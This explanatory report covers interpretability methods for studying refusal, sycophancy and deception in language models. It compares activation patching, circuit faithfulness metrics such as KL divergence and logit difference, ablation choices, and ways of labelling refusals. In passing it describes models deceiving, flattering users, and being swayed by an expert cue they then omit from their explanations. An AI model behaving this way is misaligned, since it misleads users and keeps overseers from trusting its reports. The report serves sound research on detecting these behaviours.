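# Judging explanations of refusal, sycophancy and deception in language models: behavioural and internal success criteria

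## What is being explained and what counts as success

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. Much of this research is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some of it concerns three behaviours that matter for safety: refusal, sycophancy and deception. A model refuses when it declines a request, for instance because answering could help someone do harm. A sycophantic model flatters its user or goes along with the user's mistakes. Deception is harder to define, but usually a model writes something misleading although it has the correct information.

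To explain refusal, sycophancy or deception, a researcher proposes that some part of the model's computation produces the behaviour, changes that part, and scores the result. The score can come from the text the model then writes or from numbers it computes before writing anything. The two kinds of score sometimes support different explanations, so anyone who reads that a component "causes refusal" needs to know which kind the claim is based on.

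### From prompt to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and block reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers can ask what each component contributed because the stream at any layer equals the original vectors plus everything the components have added so far. The vectors that components produce are called activations.

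After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. The software running the model then chooses a token. Under greedy decoding it takes the most probable one, and under sampling it draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the chosen token to the text and the computation starts again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds, and each choice changes the input to later rounds.

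| Stage | What exists at this point | Criterion that takes its reading here |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Activations | Internal: activation measures, such as a probe's reading |
| Output layer | Logits and probabilities for the next token | Internal: token-score measures, such as logit difference |
| Decoding | Written text | Behavioural: for example, refusal rate or restored accuracy |

### Circuits, directions, features and probes

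A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism of a behaviour. In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary". The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

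Other explanations are based on a direction in activation space along which a property seems to vary. Researchers often find such a direction by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Projecting an activation onto the direction then gives a number for how strongly the property is present. Sparse autoencoder features serve a similar purpose, but researchers need not decide beforehand what to look for. They train a second network to reconstruct the model's activations from many learned units, with a penalty that keeps most units inactive on any given input, and then try to work out what each unit responds to. A probe is simpler than either of these. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a property from activations.

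None of this yet shows that the model relies on the part in question. To test that, researchers use interventions such as ablation, which removes the contribution of a component or direction. Zero ablation replaces the contribution with zeros, which is crude because later components may depend on its usual average value. Mean ablation replaces it with that average, and the choice of sentences to average over determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This erased the information about which name was repeated but kept the information that a name belonged in that position.

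### Activation patching, necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt that brings out the behaviour, and the researcher stores the activations. In the corrupt run, it processes a similar prompt that lacks the crucial information. In the patched run, the researcher repeats one of these runs but replaces a chosen component's activation with its activation from the other run, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupt prompt is "The Louvre is in", a patch that changes the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" points to a component that deals with the landmark. Components that respond only to the sentence being in English will not show up, because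 both prompts are in English.

The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Copying a corrupt activation into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the original activation is necessary, by checking whether the behaviour weakens without it. Copying a clean activation into the corrupt run ("denoising") tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Noising (corrupting a component) and denoising (restoring a component in a corrupted run) can identify different components, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows with two toy circuits. Suppose a model refuses only if component A detects a dangerous subject and component B detects a request for instructions. Noising finds both components, because corrupting either one stops the refusal. Denoising misses both, because restoring one has no effect while the other is still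 corrupt. If either component were enough to cause the refusal, denoising would find both, but noising would miss both because the intact component would still trigger the refusal.

Real models contain backup components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, other heads that did not normally do this job took over. Such backup is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which it replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so the original component could still be detected but looked less important than it was.

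Researchers also test whole circuits for necessity, by ablating the circuit, and for sufficiency, by keeping it and replacing everything outside it. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model when run alone. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict tests: whether the circuit performs as well as the model, whether removing it removes all the relevant information, and whether it is free of superfluous connections. The two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of the four discovered in Transformer models, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two, including the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, passed none.

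### Behavioural and internal criteria

A behavioural criterion scores an explanation on the text or answer the model produces. An internal criterion scores it on quantities the model computes before producing that output, either next-token scores or activations. The two main token-score measures are logit difference, which is one possible next token's score minus another's, and KL divergence, which measures how much one next-token probability distribution differs from another.

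Researchers do not draw the line between behavioural and internal criteria consistently. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite the average change in token probabilities as an example of a "behavioural metric". Shi and colleagues treat KL divergence as a measure of how similarly two circuits behave, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses it to check whether a circuit reproduces the model's "output behavior". This usage is sensible because logits come from the model's output layer and are output relative to any single attention head. Heimersheim and Nanda accordingly class logit difference among "output based metrics", apart from readings of the model's internals.

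Other papers draw the line between behavioural and internal criteria closer to the output text. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, use "behavioral criterion" only for whether a circuit gives the same answers as the full model, and treat KL divergence and logit difference as separate faithfulness scores. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, distinguishes a "mechanistic endpoint", the next-token distribution at one position, from an "observable endpoint", the free text. This report follows these papers and counts token scores as internal, because they can change without changing a word of what a user reads.

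Under greedy decoding, token-score measures and behavioural criteria can disagree about the size of an effect. If an intervention raises a token's probability from 10 to 30 per cent while another token stays at 60, the model writes the same text as before, so a token-score measure shows a large effect and a behavioural criterion shows none. Conversely, a tiny shift in probability between two nearly tied tokens can change the rest of the reply.

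Geng and colleagues measured how often the choice of score changes which of two circuits ranks higher. They compared circuits of equal size found by four automated search methods on four language tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of the pairs, depending on the method, KL divergence gave a better score to the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well on unseen prompts. Some such disagreement is unavoidable, for the reason just given, and many of the reversals may be harmless. In a related experiment with deliberately altered circuits for the same tasks, the circuit that KL divergence wrongly ranked higher was on average only 1 to 4 percentage points worse when the replacement signals came from other prompts. With zero ablation, the average loss exceeded 25 points on two of the tasks. All four tasks have short, checkable answers, which should make them the easy case.

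### Tasks without a single right token

Early circuit researchers chose such tasks on purpose. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the Mary and John sentences, gives as one reason for choosing them that "the right answer is a single token, so success is easy to score". Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The average probability of the correct name was only 49 per cent, so the measures give different impressions of the model's success. But all three measures concern the same token, and there is no dispute about which answer is correct.

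No single token marks a refusal. A model can open with an apology, state a policy, change the subject, recommend a professional, or begin with "Sure" and then provide nothing useful. Comparing the scores of "Sorry" and "Sure" therefore measures only one way of refusing against one way of complying. Deception is even harder to identify from the text, because a deceptive answer may match an honest one, or an honest mistake, word for word. Sycophancy is sometimes easier to measure. If a user insists on a wrong answer to a factual question, a researcher can check whether the model gives the correct one. Praise for a bad poem can't be checked this way, because there is no single correct response to compare it with.

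The standard tools do not fit these behaviours well. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for discovering circuits identify the computation behind a single token, and that behaviours that span many tokens remain difficult. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) is among the papers that have extended patching to whole refusals. With any method, researchers must choose a number to represent "the model refused", and that choice limits what the experiment can support.

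### Five claims an explanation can make

"The model has a refusal mechanism" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the reported method allowed. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad experiments. Five claims are worth keeping apart:

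1. The property is represented in the activations.
2. The model uses the representation.
3. The representation determines the response.
4. It does so specifically, without changing much else.
5. Nothing else in the model does the same job.

A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations supports only the claim that those activations represent refusal. Joshi and colleagues note that an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The probe would then be accurate even if the layer it reads had no effect on whether the model refused.

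Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention and a good control. Eftekharizadeh summarises the problem as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". Models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence reporting that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but when the models then had to explain their answers, they hardly ever mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue anyway. In the most promising instance, a direction recovered the cue from the activations almost perfectly, and intervening on it shifted the next-token scores more than intervening on a comparable random direction did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent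 of the effect, so most of the effect had little to do with which option the cue named.

A model can also use a representation that does not determine what it writes. The representation may shift the model's output scores, but other components can outweigh it and leave the text unchanged. Showing that it determines the response therefore requires evidence from the response itself, and that evidence supports the claim only for the kinds of prompt the researchers tested. An intervention that changes refusal on a test set may do nothing against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards.

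Specificity is easy to neglect when the main result is good. For example, an intervention that makes a model produce gibberish will also lower its refusal rate. Barez and colleagues propose measuring specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. This score depends heavily on which controls the researcher includes.

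The hardest claim to establish is that nothing else in the model does the same job, and people who write "the refusal direction" make that claim almost by accident. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which can steer a model towards or away from refusal need not be the only structure that represents it. Results on simpler behaviour give this warning some support. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a plain copying task from five models of the open Pythia family, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, yet connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. Repeating the search on the same kind of input also produced different circuits, so finding one circuit in a single search is poor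 evidence that the model has only one.

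## The standard measures, calculated on one example

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat the model as a graph to test a circuit's faithfulness. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. They run the model on a clean prompt but replace the signal on every edge outside the circuit with the signal from a corrupt prompt. If the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupt prompt is "The key on the cabinet", only the circuit's edges carry the information that the subject is plural. If the model still prefers "are" to "is", it must have got that information through the circuit.

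The test produces two probability distributions over the next token, one from the full model and one from the circuit. The standard measures summarise the gap between them in different ways and can give very different results for the same circuit. In this invented example, a model receives a request it should refuse and can begin its reply with only four tokens: "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), "As" ("As an AI"), "Sure" or "Here" ("Here are the steps"). "I" and "As" always lead to a refusal, while "Sure" and "Here" always lead to compliance. The example is simpler than a real model so that readers can check every figure by hand.

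### The formulas

M is the full model, C is the circuit run alone, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. M assigns token *t* the probability p(t), and C assigns it q(t).

Restored accuracy needs a correct answer for every prompt. A circuit's accuracy, Acc(C), is the share of prompts on which its most probable token is the correct one. Restored accuracy compares this with the accuracy of the full model and of the empty circuit:

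restored accuracy = (Acc(C) − Acc(∅)) / (Acc(M) − Acc(∅))

If the full model answers 90 per cent of prompts correctly, the empty circuit 30 per cent and the circuit 75 per cent, the circuit restores 45 of the 60 lost percentage points, or three quarters. In experiments that repair a fault, the faulty model replaces the empty circuit in this calculation and the repaired model replaces the circuit. Restored accuracy does not measure how far the model's answer scores above the alternatives, so a correct answer counts the same whether it narrowly beats them or is nearly certain. It also does not measure whether the model and the circuit answer the same prompts correctly. If each answers 75 of 100 prompts correctly, they may both be right on as few as 50.

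Logit difference compares two tokens that the researcher has picked, *a* and *b*:

LD = logit(a) − logit(b) = ln(p(a) / p(b))

The second equality holds because softmax divides every token's score by the same sum, which cancels. All other tokens drop out of the formula, and this is both the appeal of the measure and its main weakness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the version that Wang and colleagues used to evaluate their circuit for the Mary and John sentences:

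logit difference recovered = 100 × LD(C) / LD(M)

A score of 100 per cent means the circuit separates the two tokens exactly as far as the full model does. A negative score means the circuit ranks the other token higher.

KL divergence takes in the whole distribution:

KL(M‖C) = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Because the terms are weighted by the full model's probabilities, exchanging p and q gives a different number. KL is never negative, so it does not show whether a circuit refuses too often or too rarely. It also does not account for what the tokens mean, so moving probability from "I" to "As" raises the KL even though both begin a refusal.

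Negative log-likelihood is −ln q(t\*), where t\* is one token chosen in advance. It is low when the circuit gives that token a high probability. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a copying task in which the model reads "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" and should continue with "ley". The measure does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among other tokens. If t\* is "I" and its probability falls, the value is the same whether "As" or "Here" becomes more likely.

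Any of these quantities can go into a normalised faithfulness ratio, where *m* stands for the chosen measure:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses logit difference as *m*. A circuit with f = 0 does no better than the empty circuit, and one with f = 1 matches the full model. Hanna and colleagues use the same ratio and look for circuits that reach at least 0.85 with 1 or 2 per cent of the model's edges. If *m* is the KL divergence from the full model, m(M) is zero and the ratio simplifies to 1 − KL(C) / KL(∅). Every version of the score depends on the empty circuit, and therefore on what the researcher used to replace the missing signals.

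### Two circuits, four tokens

The table shows the measures calculated for two invented circuits. It also includes refusal log-odds, defined here as the log of the ratio of the combined probability of "I" and "As" to that of "Sure" and "Here".

| | Case A: full model | Case A: circuit | Case B: full model | Case B: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
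| "As" | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "Here" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Likeliest opener | "I" | "Here" | "I" | "Sure" |
| Probability of refusal | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Refusal log-odds | 2.20 | −0.94 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Logit difference, "I" minus "Sure" | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Negative log-likelihood of "I" | 0.51 | 1.43 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| KL from the full model, in nats | 0 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.003 |

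In Case A, the full model and the circuit are both twelve times as likely to begin with "I" as with "Sure". Both logit differences are therefore ln 12, and the circuit recovers 100 per cent. The normalised ratio is also exactly 1, unless the empty circuit's logit difference is ln 12 too. Yet the circuit has mostly stopped refusing. "I" and "Sure" each lost 60 per cent of their probability to "Here", which left the ratio between them unchanged.

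A different pair of tokens would have exposed the problem. The full model also prefers "I" to "Here" by a factor of twelve, but the circuit's logit difference for that pair is ln(0.24 / 0.70), or −1.07, so logit difference recovered is −43 per cent. The same circuit on the same prompt therefore scores either 100 or −43 per cent, depending on which compliant first token the researcher compares with "I". This is less of a problem for the Mary and John sentences, because the prompt supplies the two names to compare.

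KL divergence does register the change in Case A, but indirectly. The four terms of the sum are 0.55 for "I", 0.05 for "Sure", 0.60 for "As" and −0.13 for "Here". The total is large because the refusal openers, "I" and "As", lost probability, while "Here", the token that the circuit would write, lowers the total.

Case B gives the opposite result. The circuit's distribution is almost identical to the full model's, with a KL of about 0.003 nats, but "Sure" is now more likely than "I". Under greedy decoding, the model therefore refuses and the circuit complies. Whether this is a serious failure depends on how the software chooses tokens. Over a hundred prompts like this one, replacing the model with the circuit would reduce refusals from 100 to 0 under greedy decoding, but only from about 52 to about 48 under sampling.

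KL can also be larger without a change in behaviour. Exchanging the probabilities of "I" and "As" in the full model in Case A leaves the chance of a refusal at exactly 90 per cent, but the KL is 0.21 nats, about sixty times the value in Case B.

Case B also shows that scores with similar names can differ widely. Logit difference recovered is −100 per cent, because the difference went from 0.08 to −0.08. If the empty circuit strongly favours compliance, with a logit difference of −2, the normalised ratio is (−0.08 + 2) / (0.08 + 2), or about 0.92. Both numbers come from the same two tokens, and researchers could report either as the fraction of the logit difference recovered.

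### Why researchers disagree about the best measure

Conmy and colleagues argue for KL divergence. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), starts with all of a model's edges and works backwards from the output, removing one edge at a time by replacing its signal with the one from a corrupt prompt. If the KL from the full model rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out. The threshold controls the size of the circuit. For a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

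One advantage of KL in such a search is that it needs no chosen tokens, so researchers can apply it to any next-token task. Conmy and colleagues also found logit difference unstable as a target. A circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's, because removing a component that favours the wrong answer increases the difference. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as the algorithm removed edges, while the published circuit for the Mary and John sentences has a value of 3.55. If the target is the full model's logit difference, the algorithm discards a helpful component when the current circuit is above the target but keeps the same component when the circuit is below it, so the result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the edges.

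Conmy and colleagues tested how well ACDC recovered circuits that other researchers had published. They scored recovery by the area under a curve of true against false detections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Searching with KL instead of the task's own measure raised the score from 0.59 to 0.87 for the Mary and John sentences and from 0.46 to 0.85 for the task with years. A third task, completing the documentation of a Python function, scored almost the same with either measure, although Conmy and colleagues name it as the exception to KL's good record. Another search method did better on the Mary and John sentences without KL (0.84 against 0.79). They call KL the "least flawed" measure they tried, which seems about right, and they warn that the published circuits may be incomplete.

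KL can come out infinite, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found with the model Pythia-160M in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Softmax should give every token a probability above zero, but some were so small that the computer rounded them down to zero, which made the formula divide by zero. KL also does not work with the standard form of edge attribution patching, a popular shortcut for finding circuits. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's importance from a gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as the signal on the edge changes. Hanna and colleagues point out that the KL between the unmodified model and itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero, so every edge would appear unimportant. Their own method avoids this by taking gradients at several blends of the clean and corrupt inputs.

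Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend logit difference. They patched one attention head at a time and checked which heads in the published Mary and John circuit each measure detected. That circuit includes two negative name movers, heads that push against the right name. When the corrupt prompt was an ordinary sentence with a name exchanged, logit difference and KL detected both heads, but the probability of the right name detected only one. Such heads are hard to detect with probability when it is already low. If the right name has a probability of 2 per cent in the corrupt run, such a head can lower it by at most 2 points, but can lower the logit difference by any amount.

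Zhang and Nanda praise logit difference for finding harmful heads, but ACDC missed the same heads with it because the two papers used the measure differently. Zhang and Nanda recorded each head's effect, positive or negative. Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference, and the easiest way to do that is to remove the harmful heads. Even with KL, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds.

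The same applies to refusal. Suppose a model refuses 70 per cent of a set of harmful requests because some components push towards refusing and others towards complying. A circuit containing only the components that push towards refusing might refuse every request. That circuit would perform better than the model, but it would be a worse explanation of the model because it omits the components that push towards complying.

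Mueller and colleagues think both goals are legitimate and give each its own score. They measure *f* for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them, and plot it against *k*, the proportion of edges kept. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, ∫ f dk, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, or ∫ |1 − f| dk, and zero is best. If a circuit reaches f = 1.2, the extra 0.2 improves its CPR and worsens its CMD. CPR is therefore suited to finding the components that promote a behaviour, and CMD to explaining everything the model does on the task, including what makes it fail.

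Splitting the score in two does not solve the problem in Case A, because both scores use logit difference and that circuit would count as a perfect match on both. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "no choice of *m* is perfect" and that the measure, like the corrupt prompt, helps define the task.

Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy a good measure for confirming a hypothesis, since researchers often want to know whether the model answers correctly. They advise against it when researchers are still looking for components, because it scores each prompt only as right or wrong. For that search, they prefer continuous measures that are linear in the logits. Probability is continuous but not linear in the logits, so a modest rise in logit difference at one layer can appear as a sudden jump in probability.

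Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, favour logit difference more firmly. They patched parts of the computation behind the Mary and John sentences to make the model name the wrong person, then recorded both the average fractional fall in logit difference and the share of predictions that flipped. They argue that the fall in logit difference better reflects a patch's success. This is reasonable when the aim is to locate a variable inside the model, because a patch that removed 90 per cent of the logit difference on every prompt would have found something important even if no answers flipped. But a claim about whether a model will refuse also needs the share of answers that flipped.

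### How the protocol changes the score

Even when researchers agree on the measure, they have to decide how to remove the rest of the model. To test how much such decisions matter, Miller and colleagues took the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, which had originally recovered 87 per cent of the logit difference, and varied the procedure without changing the circuit.

In the original test, Wang and colleagues ablated whole components by replacing their outputs with averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated individual edges. They got lower scores with resample ablation, which takes the replacement signal from one other prompt instead of an average over many. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those outside the circuit's specification, lowered the scores again. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. The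 version closest to the original hypothesis, which specifies both edges and token positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have settled on a different circuit if they had chosen another procedure.

The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods: replacing a key word with a similar one, and adding random noise to the vectors that represent the word. In a test of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word replacement did. For the Mary and John sentences, noise made one head that normally helps with the task appear harmful when they scored it by probability or KL. They suspect that noise gives the early layers inputs unlike those they normally process, and so disrupts the mechanism under study.

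The order of averaging and dividing can change the score as much as the choice of ablation. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85 per cent of the logit difference recovered. Dividing first gives 75 per cent and 500 per cent, which average to 288 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues divided first, the same circuit scored much higher, and on a few prompts it recovered tens of thousands of per cent.

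Miller and colleagues took the wide spread between prompts as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples. Wu and colleagues disagree. They measured unfaithfulness, defined as |1 − *f*|, and found that extreme values came mostly from prompts on which the full model's score hardly changed between the clean and corrupt versions. That change is the denominator of *f*, so when it is close to zero, even a small gap between circuit and model gives a very large ratio. On one sentence, unfaithfulness rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to around 80 as they added more, although a larger circuit should be closer to the full model. Before division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on the prompts with small denominators, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation is "largely benign".

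Their argument is a convincing defence of the circuits, but it is less reassuring for someone interested in what the model writes. In Miller and colleagues' formula, the denominator is close to zero when the model is almost undecided between two tokens. This happens in Case B, where a gap of 0.17 in logit difference is small but still enough to replace a refusal with "Sure". It makes sense to report the gap before division, the ratio, and the share of prompts on which the most likely token changed.

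Miller and colleagues also show that the correct circuit depends partly on the type of ablation. They used Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a known program instead of training. One of these models computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter "x", which requires the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves that information in place and the edge that carries it seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the edge essential. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms that appeared to fail because they used resample ablation while the answer key was based on zero ablation. With a matching key, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

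For refusal, the equivalent question is whether the mechanism includes whatever makes the model write an English sentence addressed to the user. Using a corrupt prompt that is also an English request excludes this from the circuit, as in the landmark example, whereas zero ablation includes much of it. Either answer is acceptable, but two papers that choose differently are explaining different behaviours.

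The largest effect comes from whether researchers test a circuit with only the edges that the algorithm selected or with every outgoing edge of the components those edges come from. Many papers do not discuss this choice. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the two options edge-level and source-level evaluation, and say that most studies use source-level evaluation, which is more lenient. They compared the two on the edges shared by their circuits for a copying task. In the smallest of their five Pythia models, keeping all outgoing edges added 22 percentage points of accuracy. In the largest, it added 85 points to an edge-level accuracy of 12 per cent. A reader who saw only the higher figure would think that the selected edges were almost sufficient, when most of the accuracy depended on edges that the algorithm had not selected.

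### Averages and worst cases

An average can hide the prompts on which a circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for these prompts. For each of three published circuits, it combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupt ones and calculated the circuit's KL divergence from the full model for all one million pairs.

| Task | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
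|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John sentences | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

These are large values. If the full model were certain of one token, a KL of 5.15 nats would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 0.6 per cent. The values are large partly because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired every clean prompt with every corrupt one, while earlier researchers had used pairs that differed only in the names. This meant that more unrelated information could enter through the ablated edges. Still, the prompts were ordinary sentences from the original task, and nobody had designed them to break the circuit.

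Some of the failures had a pattern. The circuit for the Mary and John sentences did worst when the gift was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in those contexts. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared the same corrupt prompt, which led the circuit to predict a parameter called "file" that was not in the clean prompt.

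The circuit for completing years failed less severely. Even in its ten worst cases, its most probable answer was the same as the full model's. Its highest KL values came from starting years such as 94, which leave few valid answers, combined with corrupt prompts ending in 01, which allow almost any. The answer can therefore stay the same at a KL of about 5 nats, even though it changed at 0.003 nats in Case B. A worst-case search by KL will find the prompts where the distributions differ most, which may not be the prompts where a refusal disappears. To find those, researchers have to search with a behavioural criterion.

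Rare failures matter more for safety than for the grammar of Mary and John, because people who want a harmful answer will try many phrasings and keep the one that works. Checking high percentiles does not require an especially large sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95 per cent chance of being at or above the true 99th percentile. This calculation applies only to prompts like those in the sample.

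### Different circuits with the same score

Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits in repeated searches, and these also performed almost equally well. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three circuits that ACDC produced under the same condition. Yet across the five models, the circuits' average accuracy on data from another run was between 99.0 and 101.7 per cent of their accuracy on data from their own run.

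The choice of edges matters, but the number of edges two circuits share is poor evidence of whether they do the same job. In the same model, two ACDC circuits extracted under the same condition shared on average 38 per cent of all the edges that appeared in either. The gradient-based method of Hanna and colleagues produced circuits of equal size that shared 28 per cent of their edges with the ACDC circuits, but their accuracy was 2 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the ACDC circuits. A single edge can be decisive. Hanna and colleagues found that plain edge attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits for subject-verb agreement until it could select 1,000 edges. Other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which is essential for the task.

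This complicates another of Wu and colleagues' findings. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups by sentence structure, with almost no overlap between the groups. They infer that the model uses different algorithms for different phrasings of one task, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because phrasings are practically unlimited. Bayat Makou and colleagues would want to see the circuits from one group tested on sentences from the other before accepting this. Wu and colleagues do describe one such failure, in which patching a circuit taken from one sentence encouraged a singular verb in another when it should have encouraged a plural one. One example is weak evidence, but if refusal works in the same way, a circuit found with blunt requests for dangerous instructions may have little to do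 with how the model refuses the same request inside a story.

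## Deciding whether a response is a refusal

To report that a model refused 90 of 100 requests, researchers have to decide which of its replies were refusals. They do this in four ways. Phrase matching searches the reply for stock wording such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Refusal log-odds, one of the scores in the four-token example above, are calculated from the probabilities of the first token, so the model doesn't have to generate a reply. A judge model reads the reply, usually with the request, and labels it. Human annotators do the same, and researchers usually treat their labels as the standard for judging the other three methods.

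All four methods misclassify some responses. These errors can make an intervention that only changes the wording appear to control refusal, or hide a real effect.

### Four replies and three verdicts

*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025), a paper on finding refusal directions, gives two examples of how first-token scoring fails. If "I" counts as a refusal opener, a reply that begins "I can do that!" is a false positive, because the model is complying. "Here's why I cannot help" is a false negative, because the model refuses but starts with a word associated with compliance. Phrase matching gets both right, since "I cannot" is on the usual lists of refusal phrases and "I can do that" is not. It fails on other replies, such as the last two in this table, which are invented examples.

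| Reply begins | First token ("I" counts as refusal) | Phrase matching | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can do that!" | Refusal | Compliance | Compliance |
| "Here's why I cannot help" | Compliance | Refusal | Refusal |
| "I cannot recommend this recipe highly enough" | Refusal | Refusal | Compliance |
| "That is a question for a lawyer" | Compliance | Compliance | Refusal |

A longer opener is less ambiguous than "I", but it is still an imperfect measure of refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored refusal by the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B would begin its reply with "I can't". About 88 per cent of the refusals among replies to 11,000 prompts began this way. Yet on a balanced sample, the score ranked a refused prompt above an answered one only 76 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent.

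### How often the labels match human judgement

Phrase matching tends to miss refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. The list's flags were correct 93 per cent of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. It would therefore have given a refusal rate of about 29 per cent, compared with 47 per cent from the human labels. A judge model trained to detect refusals came much closer, at 50 per cent.

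The judge agreed with the human consensus at a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human annotators agreed with one another at 0.81, so the judge had little room to score higher.

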